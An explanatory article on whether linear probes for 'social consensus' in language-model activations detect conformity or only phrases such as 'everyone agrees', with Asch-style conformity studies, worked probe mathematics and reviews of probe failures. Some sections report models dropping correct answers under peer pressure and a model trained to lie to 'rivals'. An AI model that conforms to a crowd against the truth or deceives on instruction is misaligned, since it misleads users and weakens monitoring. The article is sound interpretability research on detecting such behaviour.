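# Does a social-consensus probe detect conformity or only phrases such as "everyone agrees"?

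## What is a social-consensus probe, and what might it be detecting?

A social-consensus probe is a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and scores whether the text the model is reading reports general agreement. Researchers train it on texts that report agreement ("Everyone agrees that the bridge is safe") and texts that make the same claims without mentioning anyone's agreement ("The bridge is safe"). Separating the two sets well is not enough to show that the model has an internal signal for social consensus, or that such a signal shows when the model is about to go along with a crowd.

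Social-consensus probes are partly of practical interest, because language models often drop a correct answer when the prompt contains several other participants giving a wrong one. A way to detect group influence inside a model with little compute would be useful to anyone who lets models compare answers and treats their agreement as a sign that the answer is right. But the example texts tend to signal agreement with a handful of stock phrases, so a probe can do well on them by detecting only phrases such as "everyone agrees". The few direct studies of consensus probes are small, so much of the evidence on this problem comes from probes for other concepts that have the same fault.

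### Activations and linear probes

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; the model Llama-3.1-8B has 32 of them. Each layer computes an update from the vectors of the current token and the tokens before it, and adds the update to what was there already:

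$$h_{\ell+1,t} = h_{\ell,t} + u_\ell(h_{\ell,1}, \dots, h_{\ell,t})$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector for token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and $u_\ell$ is the layer's update. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream because each layer only adds to it. An activation is one such vector, made up of the numbers the model computes at one layer for one token.

Anyone building a probe therefore has to pick a layer and a token. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026), a study of models under peer pressure, uses the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to begin its answer. The last token is also a natural choice for a single sentence, since only its vector can draw on the whole sentence.

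A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant $b$ to get a score, $s(h) = w \cdot h + b$. The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of activations, and a text scores high if its activation lies far along that direction. Researchers commonly find $w$ in one of two ways.

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability that the text belongs to the consensus set,

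$$p(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

and picks the $w$ and $b$ that make the known labels most probable. With $y_i = 1$ for a consensus text and $y_i = 0$ for a neutral one, that means minimising

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p(h_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(h_i)) \,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The last term penalizes large weights. Some constraint like this is necessary because an activation has thousands of numbers, and a linear classifier trained on only a few hundred examples can fit almost any labelling, including a random one.

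The difference-of-means recipe involves no fitting at all. It takes the average activation of the consensus texts, $\mu_1$, and of the neutral texts, $\mu_0$, and sets

$$w = \mu_1 - \mu_0, \qquad b = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, w \cdot (\mu_1 + \mu_0)$$

so that the cut-off falls halfway between the two averages. Such probes also go by the name of mass-mean probes. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) applies them at the twelfth layer of Llama-3.1-8B, in a way that shows how loosely a probe's training data can fit the use people make of it. The training data contrasted likely with unlikely tokens in non-factual text, and the test data contrasted true with false statements. What the training data mark is plausibility, as the paper itself points out.

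For a consensus probe the recipe simplifies further, because the examples come in pairs. Let $x_i$ be a plain sentence and $x_i^+$ the same sentence with "Everyone agrees that" in front. With $n$ pairs,

$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big( h(x_i^+) - h(x_i) \big)$$

The probe's direction is the average change in activation from adding those three words. If the pairs cover bridges, vaccines and tax rates, most topic-specific differences average out. The changes that regularly come with the added words remain, and these reflect the words themselves as well as their meaning.

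Researchers usually report how well the probe sorts new texts as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a random consensus text above a random neutral one. Suppose three consensus texts score 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and three neutral texts score 0.9, −0.2 and −1.0. There are nine ways to pick one of each, and the consensus text scores higher in eight of them (the exception is 0.3 against 0.9), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scoring would give about 0.5. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the texts, so researchers don't need to choose a cut-off.

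### Four things the probe could detect

If the probe reaches an AUROC of 0.99 on new pairs of the same sort, it could be responding to any of at least four things.

The consensus cue is surface wording that a keyword search could find, such as "everyone agrees", "there is broad agreement", or perhaps just the word "everyone" at the start of a sentence.

Consensus content is the information that many people hold a view, however the writer words it. Keyword searches can't find it reliably because there are too many ways to convey it.

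Social pressure depends on the reader as well as the text. "Everyone agrees that the bridge is safe" puts no pressure on someone who already thinks so, but it puts some on an inspector who has found a crack and has to give her verdict next. For a language model, the nearest equivalent to the inspector's situation is a prompt that asks for its answer after a group has given one that the model would not have given by itself.

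Conformity is a change in the model's own answer towards a group's view, caused by learning that the group holds that view. Because conformity is a behaviour, reading the prompt can't show whether it occurred. That requires asking the model the same question with and without the group's view in the prompt, and comparing the answers.

On the training pair all of this runs together, or at least nothing in the pair pulls it apart. Other texts do better.

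| Text | Consensus cue | Consensus content | Social pressure | What conformity would be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Everyone agrees that the bridge is safe" | yes | yes | yes, on a reader who thinks it unsafe | a switch from "unsafe" to "safe" |
| "The bridge is safe" | no | no | none from a group | impossible, as there is no group |
| "Not everyone agrees that the bridge is safe" | yes | no | little or none | there is no agreed view to switch to |
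| "Nine of the ten engineers signed off on the bridge" | no | yes | yes, on a reader who thinks it unsafe, though one engineer held out | a switch from "unsafe" to "safe" |
| "Everyone agrees to meet at noon" | yes | no: a plan, with no view about what is true | none on any judgement | there is no question at issue |
| A bare list of six peers' votes, all for option B | no | yes, but the reader has to infer it | yes, on a reader who would choose another option | a switch to B because the peers chose it |

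A probe for the cue should score high on "Not everyone agrees" and on the meeting at noon, and low on the engineers and the list of votes. A probe for consensus content should show the opposite pattern. In principle, these four texts are enough to tell the two apart without knowing anything about the model's behaviour.

Some of the entries are debatable. The people meeting at noon do agree on something, so a researcher who counts joint plans as consensus could reasonably enter "yes" there. "Not everyone agrees" is strictly compatible with 95 per cent of people agreeing, although few writers would use it that way. It makes sense to settle such cases before looking at the scores.

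Content and pressure are harder to separate because they nearly always occur together in the table. Separating them requires giving the same sentence about the engineers to two models, one that would have called the bridge unsafe and one that would have called it safe anyway. The last column contains only descriptions of what to look for, because no choice of sentence could fill it in with a yes or a no.

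### Conformity in people

The standard way to test for conformity goes back to the psychologist Solomon Asch. In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), he described groups of seven to nine male college students who compared the lengths of lines. One card showed a single line and another showed three, and each student in turn announced which of the three matched. The task was easy because the two wrong lines were off by at least three quarters of an inch. All but one of the students were working with the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the real subject spoke.

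People who do this task alone err less than 1 per cent of the time. When a majority gave the wrong answer, Asch's 123 subjects went along with it in 36.8 per cent of their choices. Subjects varied widely: about a quarter never gave in, and some gave in nearly always. Errors rose from 3.6 per cent of choices with one opponent to 13.6 per cent with two and 31.8 per cent with three, then stayed roughly level, at 31.2 per cent with fifteen. Breaking the majority's unanimity mattered more than its size, since subjects with one truthful partner in the room erred only a quarter as often.

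Asch also interviewed his subjects afterwards, and the interviews are the most useful part of his study for working out what a probe detects. Some of those who yielded had quickly decided that they were wrong and the others were right. Some yielded to avoid spoiling the experimenter's results, and many went along even though they suspected that the others were just following the first speaker. Other subjects came to believe that the majority was correct but kept giving their own answer because they felt obliged to report what they saw. So whether subjects went along with the majority did not always show whether they believed it.

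In the same year Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, complained that investigators had used "group" influence as a label for many quite different factors. They distinguished informational from normative influence, a division that has lasted. Informational influence occurs when a person takes other people's answers as evidence about the world. If six people with good eyesight see line A, for example, she may conclude that it is line A. Normative influence comes from the wish for acceptance, as when she says A to avoid standing out, whatever she thinks of the lines. According to the textbook account in *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming*, informational influence normally produces private acceptance, a real change of opinion.

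It is unclear how far this division applies to language models. The informational half applies easily enough, since a model can treat other answers in its prompt as evidence. The normative half is harder to apply. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) note that their models faced no social evaluation and no interpersonal consequences for disagreeing, so they prefer to speak of a learned tendency to defer. Bito and colleagues do argue for normative conformity in language models, and their evidence includes a probing analysis. This question doesn't affect the definition of conformity as a change of answer, because that definition doesn't include motive.

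### Conformity in language models

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) followed Asch's design closely in *Conformity in Large Language Models*. They first asked the model a question alone. For factual questions, they kept only those it answered correctly, so that a later wrong answer could not be put down to ignorance. They then asked again in a script where the model was the last of up to ten participants and everyone before it had given the same wrong answer. In their example, the model alone named Peterhouse as the oldest college in Cambridge, but it switched to King's after the other participants had all given that answer.

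They measured the conformity level as the share of questions on which the model gave the peers' answer,

$$CL = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \mathbf{1}(\hat a_i = c_i)$$

where $S$ is the set of questions, $c_i$ the answer of the peers and $\hat a_i$ the answer of the model after seeing them. A matching resistance level counts the questions on which the model kept its first answer. The two need not add up to one, because a model can also wander off to some third answer, and on two of the datasets this happened often.

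The experiment tested four small open models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-9B), each with and without instruction tuning, on four sets of factual questions and two of opinion questions. All of them conformed to some degree, and instruction tuning reduced conformity in every model. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, conformity rose with the number of peers on both factual and opinion questions. These models are now old, but in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) still found shifts in all six recent models they tested, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They put each question to a model a hundred times with and without a made-up consensus.

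Models tended to conform more when they were less certain. Zhu and colleagues found that a model's confidence when answering alone was clearly higher on questions where it never conformed, however many peers there were, than on questions where it conformed at least once (p < 0.001). Llama-3-8B-Instruct also tended to conform more in subjects where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.777 between accuracy and conformity across the 57 subjects of the exam benchmark MMLU. This is roughly what one would expect from informational influence, because a less certain model has more reason to give weight to others' answers.

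The peers' wording also affected conformity. In the plain version, the peers gave only their answer ("Kings"). When they spoke more naturally ("I think it is Kings"), conformity rose in every model, and when they sounded sure of themselves it rose again. Hedged answers ("I guess it's Kings") lowered conformity in Gemma-2 and Llama-3 but raised it in Mistral and Qwen2. Every peer backed the same wrong college in all these versions, so the number of people holding the view did not change. A probe that responded only to phrasing might therefore correlate with conformity to some extent, because phrasing affects conformity.

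One of the paper's remedies for conformity bears even more directly on consensus probes. Zhu and colleagues replaced the list of votes with a single sentence from the organiser saying that all participants before the model had chosen a certain answer, and conformity dropped substantially. Yet that sentence looks more like a probe's training examples than the list does, because it states the unanimity outright instead of leaving the reader to notice it. At least in these models, then, the text with the stronger consensus cue produced less conformity, even though both texts conveyed the same consensus. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model attends too much to the repeated answer. They illustrate this with the attention pattern on one question, which is weak evidence for the mechanism, though the drop in conformity does not depend on that explanation.

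If repetition causes the effect, the effect may not be social at all. Zhu and colleagues ran a control in which the peers gave randomly chosen, differing answers, and the number of peers made little difference. This shows that having a conversation in the prompt is harmless by itself. But random answers remove both the repetition and the unanimity, so the control doesn't show which of them mattered.

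In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) separated the effect of repeating an answer from the effect of attributing it to speakers. They had six open models of up to 9 billion parameters answer questions, then inserted six lines asserting a wrong answer and asked again. In one version, the lines had no speaker and just repeated "The answer is B". In others, each line came from a numbered person, a named peer or a member of an expert panel. The table shows the share of initially correct answers that the models abandoned.

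| What came before the second answer | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check, with no answer asserted | 10.3% |
| Wrong answer repeated, no speaker | 66.5% |
| Wrong answer from numbered persons | 57.4% |
| Wrong answer from named, conversational peers | 66.8% |
| Wrong answer from an expert panel | 79.4% |

The models were less likely to switch to an answer when it was attributed to numbered persons than when it had no speaker. Only attribution to an expert panel increased switching much, by about 13 points. Paraphrasing the lines hardly changed the no-speaker result (65.9 per cent), so the repetition does not have to be verbatim. Most of these switches are not conformity under the strict definition, which requires the change to come from learning that a group holds the view.

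However, a model may take an unattributed statement in its prompt as coming from somebody. Hu and Qu use "speaker-free" only to mean that the prompt names no speaker, and they lean towards thinking that models treat the repeated lines as evidence. Still, a probe that scores high on the bare list of votes may be detecting either that six participants agree or that the same letter occurs six times.

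### A reported consensus without yielding

Models do not always follow a consensus they register, so a probe for consensus content is not necessarily a probe for conformity.

Bajaj and Tiganj told four models that a number of friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer to a yes-or-no question. When told that nine experts had given a wrong answer on a reading-comprehension test, the models gave that answer 36.5 per cent of the time. When told that nine language models had given it, they did so 16.0 per cent of the time, not far above the 10 to 12 per cent of questions they got wrong without any report of others' answers. Friends had about as little effect as language models. Every prompt reported a unanimous view, but the models mostly did not follow it.

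The friends' view did affect Llama 3.3 70B, one model for which Bajaj and Tiganj could look at the probabilities behind the answer. A wrong report from nine friends moved the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers) towards the friends' answer by 2.31 on average, while the same report from nine experts moved them by 7.97. A shift of 2.31 changes the answer only where the model was not very sure to begin with.

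Labels unrelated to competence can also change how often models conform. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed twelve open models wrong answers that seven peers all agreed on. Without group labels, the models adopted the wrong answer in 13.3 per cent of trials. When the prompt assigned the model to "Group Blue", the rate was 16.4 per cent with peers also labelled Blue and 4.2 per cent with peers from "Group Green". The peers' answers and number were the same in all three conditions.

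Ni and Zou come closest to examining a model's internal activations under this kind of pressure. They used questions with an unstated middle step, such as asking for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands without ever mentioning Spain. Three scripted peers then gave a wrong answer that followed from a different middle step. Ni and Zou did not need to train a probe because they used a lens, a method that translates an activation into the vocabulary words it favours. They counted how often the middle step appeared among the top 100 words and subtracted the same count for an unrelated control. Among agents that had given in to the peers, the original middle step still exceeded the control by 0.85 in Qwen3.5-4B, 0.22 in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.24 in Gemma-4-E4B, but by a negligible 0.03 in Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests that, in at least the first three models, an agent can change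 its answer without changing the premise behind it.

Ni and Zou have weaker evidence for the opposite case, in which an agent represents the peers' view but keeps its own answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the middle step behind the peers' answer appeared at 0.16 in agents that kept their own answer, compared with 0.02 when a peer had only mentioned that answer in passing. The other two models showed almost no difference. Ni and Zou label this comparison exploratory, and they read out a country or city connected with the peers' answer, which is quite different from a representation of the fact that everyone agrees.

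Ni and Zou's most striking result does not depend on a readout. Qwen3.5-4B conformed to the three peers on 8 per cent of questions when its own earlier answer was visible in the conversation. When Ni and Zou replaced that answer with the words "(answer submitted)" and left the peers' statements unchanged, it conformed on 89 per cent. Any label that depends only on what the peers said is identical in the two versions, so a probe that had learned such a label perfectly would give the same output for both.

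## Why can high accuracy not show which of them the probe learned?

Accuracy is the share of texts on which a probe's output matches a label. If two labels match each other on every text, the probe has the same accuracy for both, so even 100 per cent accuracy doesn't show which one the probe learned. This happens with pairs such as "Everyone agrees that the bridge is safe" and "The bridge is safe", where the first text has both the cue and the content, and the second has neither.

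### The same labels give the same probe

Suppose a researcher wants a probe for consensus content, a colleague wants a detector of stock phrases, and they share the same $n$ training texts. The researcher sets $z_i = 1$ if text $i$ reports that many people hold a view, and the colleague sets $c_i = 1$ if it contains a phrase such as "everyone agrees". Each then fits a logistic regression to their own labels. The loss depends on the activations and the label values, but not on what the labels mean. If $c_i = z_i$ for every text, the two losses are equal for every choice of $w$ and $b$, so they have the same minimum and both people get the same probe. The difference-of-means method also gives them the same probe, since both people sort the texts into the same two groups before averaging.

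More texts of the same kind don't help, and neither do held-out texts from the same template, because the two labels coincide there too. Cross-validation and confidence intervals estimate how well the probe will do on further texts like these. A cue probe and a content probe would give the same answers on all such texts, so no number of them can show which kind the probe is.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls complete agreement between candidate labels on the training data "perfect aliasing". The argument concerns what the probe's score means. It doesn't imply that the optimisation has several solutions, or that the model keeps cue and content in separate directions. The labels don't determine how the probe will score "Not everyone agrees that the bridge is safe", which contains the cue without the content. That depends on the model's activations and the training recipe,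 and the only way to find out is to test the probe on such texts.

### A game with allies and rivals

Jayabahu acknowledges that the general objection is old. The new part is an experiment in which the two candidate labels agree on every training example and disagree on every test example.

In each trial, the system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the prompt reassigns those letters to 0 and 1 on each trial, so no letter has a fixed meaning.

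The true bit and the answer that the task prescribes are therefore equal on every ally trial and opposite on every rival trial. A truth probe trained on ally trials is also a probe for the prescribed answer. Its AUROCs for the two labels on rival trials must sum to one. If $s_1$ is the score of a random rival trial whose true bit is 1, and $s_0$ the score of one whose true bit is 0, then

$$A_{\text{truth}} = P(s_1 > s_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1 = s_0)$$

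The prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the true bit is 0, so the same score judged against the prescribed answer gives

$$A_{\text{answer}} = P(s_0 > s_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1 = s_0) = 1 - A_{\text{truth}}$$

This follows from arithmetic and would hold even for random scores. The experiment was needed to find out where between 0 and 1 the truth AUROC falls.

Reward training had taught a Gemma-2-9B model to answer falsely on every rival trial. At this model's final layer, the ally-trained probe had a truth AUROC of 0.006 ± 0.005 over three training runs, so it predicted the prescribed answer almost perfectly. A probe trained on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label, reached 1.000 in all three runs. A linear probe could therefore still recover the truth from the same activations, though someone who saw only the 0.006 might have concluded that the model had learned to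 hide or discard it.

Jayabahu cautions that the mixed probe trained on 700 examples and the ally probe on about 350, and that only the mixed probe had labelled rival trials. No run gave both probes equal amounts of data. So the result shows that the true bit was recoverable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

The mixed probe may also have read a retained copy of the prompt, which states the bit outright, much as a consensus probe may read a retained copy of "everyone agrees". Jayabahu tested this with a bit that the model had to work out by comparing two quantities. In a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to deceive rivals, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was not copying a prompt token in that case. A similar delay might weakly suggest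 that a consensus probe depends on more than a phrase, but recognising a short phrase also takes some processing.

A probe trained on aliased labels can still track the truth. A Llama-3.1-8B and a Mistral-7B model learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-trained probes still scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on rival trials. These probes had the same ambiguous labels as the one that scored 0.006. An aliased consensus probe could likewise turn out to be a fairly good content probe, but its accuracy on aliased texts is no evidence either way. Jayabahu found two probes that were both perfect on ally trials but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

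### A worked example with two features

A model with only two numbers in its activations is enough to show how a probe can end up following the cue. Let $c = +1$ if a text contains the consensus cue and $-1$ if it doesn't, and let $z = +1$ or $-1$ in the same way for consensus content. Suppose the activation is

$$h = (3c,\; z)$$

The model registers both features, but the cue moves the activation three times as far.

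In training, $c = z$ throughout, so every consensus text has the activation $(3, 1)$ and every neutral text has $(-3, -1)$. The difference of means is

$$w = (3,1) - (-3,-1) = (6, 2)$$

which points the same way as $(3, 1)$. The midpoint of the two averages is zero, so $b = 0$. Using the shorter vector, the score is

$$s = 3 \cdot 3c + 1 \cdot z = 9c + z$$

The cue counts nine times as much as the content in the probe's score, although it is only three times as large in the activation, because its size enters through both the activation and the weight. With balanced data, penalised logistic regression finds the same direction. All the training activations lie on the line through $(3,1)$, so any weight component perpendicular to that line would add to the penalty without improving the fit.

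| Text | Cue $c$ | Content $z$ | Score $9c+z$ | Probe's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Everyone agrees that the bridge is safe" | +1 | +1 | 10 | consensus |
| "The bridge is safe" | −1 | −1 | −10 | neutral |
| "Not everyone agrees that the bridge is safe" | +1 | −1 | 8 | consensus |
| "Nine of the ten engineers signed off on the bridge" | −1 | +1 | −8 | neutral |

The probe sorts the two kinds of training text perfectly, but as a content probe it is wrong on every text where cue and content disagree. The model still represents content in its second number, so the probe's errors on those texts don't show that the model lacks the information.

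Now suppose a different model has activations $(c, 3z)$. The same method on the same texts gives the score $c + 9z$, which is right about content in all four rows. Training accuracy is 100 per cent in both models. In general, activations $(\alpha c, \beta z)$ give the score $\alpha^2 c + \beta^2 z$, and whichever feature is larger in the activations decides the conflicting cases. Nobody training a consensus probe knows $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in advance.

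Real activations are noisy and have thousands of coordinates, and cue and content are unlikely to occupy just one each. But the failure in the example requires only that a stock phrase affects the activations more than the fact it reports does.

A test set with a few conflicting texts may not reveal the problem if the researcher reports one pooled figure. For the probe with the score $9c+z$, suppose cue and content disagree in 5 per cent of the consensus texts and 5 per cent of the neutral ones. Its accuracy for content is 95 per cent, and its AUROC is 0.9975 because a consensus text without the cue (−8) still outranks an ordinary neutral text (−10). On a test set with equal numbers of all four kinds of text, accuracy drops to 50 per cent, but the AUROC for content is still 0.75. A reader could mistake this for a mediocre content probe, although it gets every conflicting text wrong, so the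 conflicting texts need to be scored separately.

### When cue and content mostly agree

In real-world texts, stock phrases such as "everyone agrees" would not coincide perfectly with reports of agreement. Some writers report agreement in their own words, and some use the stock phrases for other purposes. How much these mismatches help separate the two depends on how the probe is trained.

It helps the difference of means very little. If cue and content agree in a share $r$ of the training texts of each class, the average cue among the consensus texts is $2r - 1$, and the score for the model with activations $(3c, z)$ becomes

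$$s = 9(2r-1)\,c + z$$

The probe gets the conflicting texts wrong whenever $9(2r-1) > 1$, which means $r$ above 5/9, or about 56 per cent. Even if two fifths of the training texts broke the pattern ($r = 0.6$), the probe would still follow the cue. The cue drops out altogether only when cue and content vary independently ($r = 0.5$), which is why crossed training data is used.

A classifier that maximizes the gap between the classes does much better here. Logistic regression tends towards this classifier when the classes are separable and the penalty is weak. In this example, a single conflicting training text is enough to ensure that the maximum-gap classifier puts no weight on the cue, because only the content coordinate separates all the texts.

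In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that a probe trained to maximize the gap between classes can put weight on a correlated feature even when the concept's own features already separate the classes perfectly. The correlation only needs to hold for the examples closest to the boundary that a probe using only the concept's features would draw.

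Four texts show how this comes about. Let the first coordinate be the cue and let the second measure how strongly the text conveys agreement:

- consensus texts at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 3)$
- neutral texts at $(-1, -1)$ and $(1, -3)$

The second coordinate alone separates the classes. The texts nearest its boundary, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, are at a distance of 1, and in both the cue agrees with the label. A probe that gives cue and content equal weight, $w \propto (1,1)$, keeps every text at a distance of about 1.41. Training favors this wider gap, even though the cue does not improve accuracy. The resulting probe gives a negative score to a new text at $(-1, 0.5)$, which conveys a mild consensus in unfamiliar words, and so labels it neutral. A probe that used only the second coordinate would classify it correctly.

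Kumar and colleagues assume that the concept and the correlated feature occupy separate coordinates of the representation, as they do here. They chose this assumption to make the probe's task as easy as possible, so one shouldn't expect a probe to do better on messier activations.

Partial aliasing at least leaves some conflicting texts to test on, if the dataset is large enough. Jayabahu gives a simple floor for the number of examples. If two labels agree at a rate $p$ above one half, and the test needs at least $n_{\min}$ examples where they disagree, then

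$$N \ge \frac{n_{\min}}{1-p}$$

To get 25 texts on which the two labels differ, a researcher needs about 500 texts if the labels match 95 per cent of the time, and about 2,500 if they match 99 per cent of the time. If the labels always match, no sample is large enough. These sizes are only the minimum needed to have cases to examine. The 25 texts may still be too few for a precise answer, and they may not include both texts with the phrases but no agreement and texts with agreement but no phrases.

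### Why tests for memorisation miss the problem

Researchers have long known that a probe's accuracy can overstate what the model represents, and they have standard controls for this. Most of these controls address the worry that a powerful enough probe could learn almost any labelling by itself, not whether the probe learned conformity or only phrases.

The simplest is to shuffle the labels among the examples and train again. If the probe fits shuffled labels as well as real ones, its fit to the real ones is no evidence about the model. The best-known refinement comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For their control task they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word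 occurred. Since the tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They then defined

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the control task, and the difference, its selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real task but made the probe far better at memorising meaningless labels. This is a good argument for linear probes, and consensus probes usually are linear.

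A probe that follows the phrase "everyone agrees" uses a real pattern rather than memorising arbitrary labels, because the phrase is in the text, the model represents it, and it predicts the label. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to both the phrase and the content, so a cue probe and a content probe both fall to chance. In the two-feature example, the training activations take only two values, and after shuffling, about half of the texts at each value carry each label, so no probe could do much better than 50 per cent. The probe that gets every conflicting text wrong still scores 100 per cent on the real labels. Its selectivity is therefore about 50 points, the most one could expect when the classes are balanced.

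Control tasks can give some evidence about reliance on individual words. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read off the first layer, and that probes there may use it as a shortcut to the part of speech. A similar comparison could indicate that a layer keeps a lot of information about exact wording, but it wouldn't show whether a particular consensus probe used that information.

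Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, taking the probe's complexity into account. This separates real tasks from control tasks much more sharply. For the first layer of ELMo and a probe with two hidden layers, accuracy was 97.5 per cent on parts of speech and 91.9 per cent on the control task, while the code lengths were 85 and 470 kilobits. But the measure cannot tell cue labels from content labels when they are aliased, because identical labels take the same number of bits to transmit. If anything, a probe that relies on a crude cue will score especially well, because a simple rule gives a short code.

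### Probes that found something else

A probe could therefore follow the wrong feature without losing accuracy. There is evidence that probes for other concepts do this in practice, but none of it comes from consensus probes.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes on ResNet50, an image-classification network, to detect 148 concepts such as "car" or "horse". They trained each probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without it, then collected 50 further images that did not contain the concept but that the probe classified as containing it. For each concept, they trained a second probe with these false positives in place of the real examples. The second probes still detected the real concepts with an average accuracy of 74 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for the ordinary probes and 50 per cent for chance.

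The two probes also had similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical directions, 0 unrelated ones). For comparison, the probes for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44. Visualisations of the ordinary "car" probe showed roads and vegetation. The researchers conclude that much of the accuracy of ordinary probes comes from features that merely accompany the concept.

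That conclusion is probably broadly right but somewhat too strong. The second probe's training images were selected because they lay far along the first probe's direction, so the second probe was bound to inherit some of that direction, including any part that really does track the concept. A cat that passes for a dog has fur and four legs, which are features of dogs and not just background. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that moving activations along the "dog" direction raised the network's predictions for dog breeds about 70 per cent of the time. For most other classes the figure was near 50 per cent, as expected for an irrelevant concept. So the ordinary probes had captured something of the concept. The experiment does show that a probe can come within seven points of the usual accuracy without training on any true examples.

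A researcher could apply the procedure to consensus probes with little change. They could train a probe on decoys such as "Everyone agrees to meet at noon", which contain the phrase but report no view about what is true, and test how well it detects real reports of consensus. If this probe did almost as well as the ordinary one, the ordinary probe's accuracy would be weak evidence that it had learned content rather than phrasing.

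An earlier case from language models comes even closer to the subject, because the distracting feature was somebody's opinion. In 2022 and 2023 there was a good deal of interest in finding a model's knowledge without any labels. Contrast-consistent search, a method from Burns and colleagues, takes a question and forms two versions of it, one ending in "yes" ($x^+$) and one in "no" ($x^-$). It looks for a probe whose probabilities for the two versions add up to one and are not both near one half. For each question the loss is

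$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the question can behave this consistently, although the hope had been that few features other than truth would. Let $h$ be 1 for any chosen set of questions and 0 for the rest, and set $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The first term of the loss is then zero, and so is the second, because one of the two probabilities is always zero. A probe for whether the question contains the letter Q would achieve a perfect loss, if the activations made it possible to build one.

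They then showed that this happens. To each prompt containing a film review, they added a sentence saying that a character called Alice thinks the review is positive or negative, chosen at random. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, the unsupervised probes accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not whether the review was positive. In a simpler version, each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", and many of the probes learned to detect which word was there.

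Every modified prompt in the Alice experiment also contained the sentence "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers," so the probes can't have used it to tell those prompts apart. The experiment showed that the probes had learned the wrong feature, but not whether that feature was Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes could instead have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's sentence matched the one at the end of the prompt.

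Consensus probes are normally trained with labels, and ordinary logistic regression with the correct labels worked well in all of these experiments. But Alice's opinion was random with respect to the review, so a probe could not match the correct labels by tracking her opinion. In a typical consensus dataset, the labels don't separate cue from content, so a probe can still learn whichever feature is most prominent, as it did without labels.

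### When the cue is good enough

One may reasonably ask whether it matters what the probe learned, as long as it works. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of someone who takes smoke as a stand-in for fire when deciding whether to send firefighters. Smoke is useful for that decision even though it is not fire.

How good a stand-in is can be put in numbers with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

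$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here $H(X)$ is the entropy of $X$, its average uncertainty in bits, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $Y$ is known. Suppose half the texts in a collection report a consensus. If cue and content always agree, the cue gives the full one bit of information about the content. At 95 per cent agreement in both classes it gives 0.71 bits, and at 75 per cent only 0.19. A proxy becomes less useful quite fast as exceptions increase, and how common they are depends on where the texts come from, not on the probe.

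A cue probe is good enough for sorting texts that resemble its training texts when mistakes do little harm. Someone who wants to find likely reports of agreement in a large archive, and who will read the hits, can use one without caring what it detects. It can also give a rough count of such reports if someone has checked, on a sample from the same archive, how often the phrases appear without a report of agreement and how often such reports appear without the phrases. A keyword search might do both jobs as well with less effort.

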